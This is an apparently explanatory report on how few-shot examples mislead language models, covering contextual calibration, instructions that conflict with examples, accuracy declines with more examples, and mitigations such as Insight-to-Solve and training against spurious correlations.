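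If $p_k$ is the probability of label $k$ for a real input and $c_k$ is its probability for the empty one, the calibrated probability is

$$q_k = \frac{p_k / c_k}{\sum_j p_j / c_j}$$

The denominator makes the results sum to 1 and doesn't affect which label scores highest. Suppose the same prompt gives a real review a 60% chance of being positive. Dividing by the empty input's probabilities gives 0.60/0.618 = 0.971 for "positive" and 0.40/0.382 = 1.047 for "negative", or 48.1% and 51.9% after renormalising, so the answer changes to "negative". With two labels, calibration amounts to moving the cut-off for "positive" from 50% to the empty input's score, here 61.8%.

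Calibration divides the odds of a label by the same number for every input. This exactly corrects a constant lean but doesn't help with a pattern that depends on the input. In the invented example below, a review's sentiment alone would make the correct label twice as likely as the wrong one. In one prompt, the examples multiply the odds of "positive" by 4 for every input. In the other, they multiply those odds by 8, but only if the review contains the word "food". The table gives the probability of "positive".

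| Input | Constant lean, before | Constant lean, calibrated | "Food" pattern, before | "Food" pattern, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive review with "food" | 89% | 67% | 94% | 94% |
| Positive review without "food" | 89% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Negative review with "food" | 67% | 33% | 80% | 80% |
| Negative review without "food" | 67% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Empty input | 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

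Calibration corrects both kinds of negative review under the constant lean. It does nothing under the "food" pattern, because the empty input doesn't contain the word and the model already scores it as evenly balanced. No other cut-off would work either. The negative review with "food" scores higher than the positive one without it, so any cut-off that labels the first as negative does the same to the second. Adding "food" to the empty input would correct the negative review but mislabel the positive one, which would drop to 20%.

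Zhao and colleagues averaged the results from three empty inputs: "N/A", a blank, and a marker that stands for a hidden word. The choice of empty input matters somewhat. On film reviews, with one example in the prompt, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% using "the" as the empty input and 79.0% using the average of three.

Calibration produced large gains where GPT-3 strongly favored certain answers. On the 14-topic task, it raised the 2.7-billion-parameter model's one-example score from 25.9% to 61.6%. On film reviews with four examples, it raised the same model's score from 59.1% to 79.9%, but the 175-billion-parameter model's score only from 93.6% to 94.3%. On one of the sentence-pair tasks, the 175-billion-parameter model scored 62.9% with one example and 62.8% after calibration, so a constant bias toward certain answers was probably not its main problem there.

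Zhao and colleagues also used labelled data to search for the best fixed weights on a news-topic task, and contextual calibration came surprisingly close to their accuracy. This is a good result for the method, but it also means fixed reweighting could correct almost none of the remaining errors on that task.

*Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* (2022) tested contextual calibration on BLOOM, an open model. With four examples, contextual calibration raised the average score from 71.7 to 75.9, and the paper's own method raised it to 78.5. Contextual calibration slightly lowered the score on some tasks.

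Calibration doesn't suit the researcher's copying problem, because the phrase to copy is different for every passage and an empty input can't reveal how strongly the model favours it. Zhao and colleagues did apply calibration to free-form answers, but only to the first token, and it made almost no difference once the larger models had four examples. Calibration suits a lenient grader much better, because the grader has two fixed labels and seems to lean towards one of them. The developer needs access to the label probabilities, which commercial services don't always provide. Calibration is also harder when a model reasons before it answers, because its label probabilities depend on the reasoning it has just written.

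### Stating the rule in words

The researcher's original instruction, "Answer the question about the passage", fits both copying a phrase from the passage and the intended task. She could add: "If no phrase in the passage answers the question, work out the answer from what the passage states. If the passage doesn't contain enough information, say so." Unlike calibration, the added instruction can correct a pattern that depends on the input. She also doesn't need to have noticed the pattern, as she would to write counter-examples, because she only has to describe the task she wants.

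In the inference account, an instruction raises the weight of the intended task before the examples have any effect. Suppose the odds start at 3 to 1 in favour of copying, and the instruction shifts them towards the intended task by a factor of 100, so that the intended task is ahead by about 33 to 1. If each copied answer doubles the odds of copying, as it might when a correct answer has many possible wordings, five such answers make the two rules about equally likely, and a sixth puts copying ahead by about 2 to 1. An instruction that works with three examples could therefore fail with ten.

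The effect of an instruction depends on the model. In the experiments by Si and colleagues, instructions barely affected the original GPT-3 but often changed the choices of its instruction-trained successor. Later chat models have had much more instruction training, but examples can still override their instructions.

*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tested whether models follow an instruction when the examples contradict it. A user told the model to behave in a certain way, such as always outputting a particular token, answering in a particular language or adopting a persona. The experimenters then inserted up to 50 assistant turns that did something else. Across 13 models and 16 instructions, each model's average rate of following the instruction ranged from 1% to 99% and was largely unrelated to standard measures of capability. A prompt author therefore can't assume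 that a model with good benchmark scores will follow the instruction over the examples.

This conflict is harder than the one in the researcher's prompt. The inserted turns openly break the instruction, so the model can't follow both the turns and the instruction. Her copied answers are correct for their own questions and break no rule, so her instruction should be easier for the model to follow.

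*IHEval* (2025) tested models in conversations where a system message set formatting rules. Scores fell from 79.6 to 68.9 and then to 59.5 as more of the conversation conflicted with those rules. The conflicts could come from the previous user instruction or the model's own previous response, so these figures don't isolate the effect of examples.

A single sentence can be enough to stop a model from following an instruction. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, using 870 ordered pairs made from 30 words. In their example, the model must read "letter" as "mouse" and then complete "The cat chased the tiny gray", so the substitute word "letter" should replace the normal word "mouse". Averaged over all pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the substitute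 word from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the normal word from 18% to 2%.

They then put one sentence between the instruction and the test. "The letter eats crumbs", which uses the word as instructed, changed almost nothing. "The mouse eats crumbs", an ordinary sentence, made "mouse" more likely than "letter" again. The added sentences had very little effect without the redefinition, so the change came from how the sentence related to the instruction.

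The model may not have been disobeying the instruction, although Goworek and Dubossarsky describe the added sentence as flipping it. The model had been told how to interpret "letter", but not to avoid "mouse" for the animal. A reader of the ordinary sentence could reasonably conclude that both words are now acceptable. Their other reversal is harder to explain this way, because the added sentence implied the opposite of the instructed meaning. The experiment also covers only one fairly small model, on a task that contradicts what the model has learned about the two words.

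Prompt writers should check every example against the instruction. If the instruction asks for full sentences but the example answers are fragments, it is unclear which the model should follow. An instruction about how to treat the examples can also help. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the system message helped by marking harmful text as untrusted.

### When more examples lower accuracy

Removing the examples removes anything the model learned from them, right or wrong. It also removes the distraction they cause, which neither calibration nor a counter-example can do. A counter-example might add to the distraction by making the prompt longer.

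The two problems should look different in a test. A wrong pattern lowers accuracy mainly on cases where it conflicts with the correct answer, and often raises accuracy where it agrees. The wrong answers also match the pattern. Distraction should lower accuracy in both kinds of case and produce many kinds of error. The three studies below report overall accuracy without separating the two kinds of case, so the evidence for their explanations is less direct.

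Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025), in *The Few-shot Dilemma*, gave seven models between 0 and 160 examples of software requirements. The task was to decide whether each requirement was functional (what the software must do) or non-functional (a quality such as security or speed). They chose examples that shared distinctive words with the new requirement and took equal numbers from each class. On the larger of two datasets, most models did best with about 5 to 20 examples, but they responded differently to more:

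- GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B gradually got worse.
- DeepSeek-V3 levelled off.
- Llama-3.2-3B got worse from the start.
- Mistral-7B kept improving.

When the models had to choose among 12 classes in the other dataset, the two Llama models and Gemma declined sharply. The two GPT models didn't drop much, and DeepSeek-V3 improved noticeably between 120 and 160 examples. Tang, Tuncel and colleagues conclude that the turning point depends on how well a model handles long prompts and how relevant the examples are.

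Llama-3.2-3B's errors suggest more than one problem. With more than 20 examples on the two-class task, it either labeled every requirement functional or gave seemingly random answers. The classes were balanced, so label frequency can't explain the bias toward that label. On the 12-class task, the model often assigned several classes to one requirement, which none of the intended labels allowed. That looks more like a failure to follow the task than a rule learned from the examples.

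The models needed fewer examples after the experimenters relabelled the data to match the current version of an industry standard. The new labels may have better matched what the models had already learned, although the relabelling also reduced the number of classes from 12 to 9.

### Worked examples and reasoning models

Worked examples can do more damage to reasoning models. *From Harm to Help* tested Qwen3 models and two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. For each question, the experimenters added similar solved problems to the prompt, with R1's full reasoning. One example lowered accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, accuracy fell by 1 to 5% with one example and 4 to 8% with three. Every model got worse on both tests, including one with 32 billion parameters.

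The paper gives two explanations: models copy steps from a similar-looking example, as with the digit puzzle described earlier, or they fail to apply an example's useful method to a new problem. In one case of the second kind, the example lists pairs of neighbouring items that can't go together. The new problem allows two neighbouring chairs to be occupied but not three in a row. The model should have listed the forbidden groups of three in the same way, but it ruled out any two neighbouring chairs being occupied.

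That error looks like a wrong pattern, because the rule about pairs came from the example. A physics error in the same paper doesn't look like one, because the model left out a step that the example showed, correcting a particle's lifetime for time dilation before calculating how far it travels. The model would have used the right method if it had copied the example more closely.

Length may explain part of the damage. The reasoning in the AIME examples averaged about 6,100 tokens, so three examples would add about 18,000 tokens before the question. The experiment did not include a control with unrelated text of the same length, which would have helped separate the effect of distraction from that of misleading content. An unfamiliar style is a less likely cause for the two models trained on R1's reasoning, because the examples were in the same style.

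A simple repair is to let the model write its reasoning while it can see the example, then remove the example before it writes the answer. This recovered some of the loss, but the model still scored lower than it did without examples. A longer procedure, Insight-to-Solve (I2S), did better. The model compares the example question with the new one, extracts any methods that should carry over, and then solves the new question without seeing the worked solution. I2S+ adds rounds of checking and revision. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2025.

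| Model | No examples | I2S | I2S+ | Vote among 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0% | 48.0% | 51.3% | 52.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0% | 54.0% | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0% | 41.3% | 42.7% | 44.7% |

I2S also raised GPT-4.1's score from 34.0% to 48.0%. But a vote among 32 independently generated answers (last column), which uses roughly as many model calls as I2S+, did slightly better than I2S+ on all three models. On GPQA Diamond, I2S+ was ahead for two of the three, by 2.7 and 0.5 points. Much of the gain could come from the extra computation rather than the examples. I2S without revision beat a vote among three answers in every comparison, though sometimes by only 0.1 or 0.2 points. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a difference of 3 points is about one problem.

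### The cost of an unfamiliar style

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* suggests that the style of the examples can distract a model. It tested three models from 2024 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mathstral-7B, which specialises in mathematics. The examples were either human-written solutions from the dataset or correct solutions the same model had produced earlier. The table gives results with eight random examples, averaged over ten runs.

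| Prompt | Mathstral | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| Problem and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Eight solutions from the dataset | 73.0% | 86.4% | 79.8% |
| Eight of the model's own solutions | 83.3% | 89.4% | 75.8% |
| Eight of its own solutions, written step by step | 85.5% | 91.5% | 82.0% |

Dataset examples lowered Mathstral's score by nearly 11 points, while examples using its own solutions lowered it by half a point. Both sets were correct and dealt with the same kind of problem, so having examples in the prompt can't have been the main cause of the drop. The paper attributes the difference to the effort of adapting to someone else's style and format. It describes a trade-off in which examples guide a model towards step-by-step reasoning but also distract it, and the guidance helps little if the model already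 reasons that way. Llama often didn't reason step by step, and dataset examples raised its score by 12.5 points, although the five-word instruction raised it slightly more.

The evidence for Qwen is weaker than the paper's text suggests. The text lists Qwen's best score with dataset examples as 83.4%, but the highest such score in the paper's results is 87.6%, only one point below the score for the problem alone.

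Style also makes distraction harder to distinguish from a wrong pattern. If the human solutions skip steps and Mathstral learns to skip them too, it has picked up an unintended pattern from correct examples. The pattern doesn't imply any particular wrong answer, so the usual test with conflicting cases wouldn't detect it. The researcher could check for it by comparing the length and layout of outputs with and without the examples.

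The method of extracting answers could easily have hidden the decline. When the experimenters searched for a number after four hash signs, the dataset's own format, Qwen's accuracy rose from 3.0% with one example to 81.1% with 16, because the extra examples had taught it where to put the answer. When they instead asked the model to restate its final answer as a number, accuracy on the same solutions fell from 86.9% to 84.5%, so the extra examples had not taught it to solve the problems better.

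A format instruction had the same effect with far fewer examples. With one example, the instruction reduced the share of Qwen's answers in an invalid format from 96.5% to 0.7%. But it also lowered accuracy with one example from 86.9% to 83.4%, even when the experimenters asked for the number separately.

### What examples provide that instructions may not

A prompt without examples is not the right default for every task. In a 2026 test, examples still slightly helped GPT-5.2 with classification. Ought also improved its system's answers about research papers by adding examples that showed how much detail to include.

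A single example can also show the model what form an answer should take. In one test by Zhao and colleagues, the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 had to extract the departure date from a flight request. It scored 4.0% with no examples and 97.9% with one. Only exact matches with the expected text counted, so the model may have found the date even without an example but written it in the wrong form. An instruction might have achieved the same, but its author would have had to work out exactly which words belong in the answer.

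Style is even harder to describe. The researcher may want answers that are brief but not abrupt, keep the paper's technical terms and mention uncertainty only when it matters. Two readers would interpret a written description of that style differently, and three good answers might convey it better. To limit the risk of teaching unintended patterns, she can first write instructions for whatever she can describe, then add only as many examples as the remaining details need, with answers that vary in form. She can then compare this prompt with one that has no examples to see whether they are worth keeping.

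### Training a model to resist misleading examples

The remaining approach is to change the model so that misleading examples have less effect. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tried this with a small transformer (80 million parameters) that classified images and wasn't a language model. It received up to 512 examples, each a numerical representation of an image followed by a label, and had to label a new image.

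The main task was to tell land birds from waterbirds. In 90% of the examples in each class, land birds appeared in front of land and waterbirds in front of water, so the background was an unintended pattern. These examples are agreeing cases in this report's terms. The other 10% had the opposite background and are conflicting cases.

Ordinary training failed in two ways. Because the task never changed, the model memorised it and ignored the examples, performing about the same with 512 as with 2. It was also considerably less accurate on conflicting cases. Harutyunyan and colleagues made two changes:

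1. They shuffled the order of the numbers representing the images, using a different order for each training sequence. The model could no longer memorise the task and had to work it out from the examples.
2. They kept the link between bird and background in the examples but broke it in the questions, which used all four combinations equally often. Relying on the background therefore no longer paid off in training.

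The resulting model did better on the bird task than two established training methods at almost all numbers of examples. The experimenters then made the test harsher by adding a strong artificial background signal to the image representations. Without further training, the model got 100% of agreeing cases right and 0% of conflicting ones. When they instead asked it to identify the background, its accuracy was 54.4%, close to guessing. It seems to have learned to ignore this particular background rather than to detect misleading features in general. On new tasks with no misleading feature, it told pairs of bird species apart with 99.7% accuracy.

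They then trained on many tasks, using photographs from 191 categories of living things. For each task, they created a misleading feature by giving some images from one category part of the representation of images from the other. The new model hardly relied on such features in categories it had never seen. On the original bird task, it did about as well as the model trained on that task and better than the established methods.

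On the harsher version, the model failed completely, while the established methods gave meaningful results with 32 or more examples. When the background signal was weaker, what the model had learned still transferred until the signal reached about 40% of the average size of an image's representation. Harutyunyan and colleagues suspect that the model had specialised in the kind of misleading feature they had added during training.

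This is hard to apply to the researcher's prompt for two reasons. The study's examples included some conflicting cases, about 25 for each of the two unusual combinations in a full set of 512, whereas her three demonstrations include none. The best version of the model trained on many tasks also required a label for the misleading feature in every example. If she knew the feature well enough to label it, she could write a counter-example instead.
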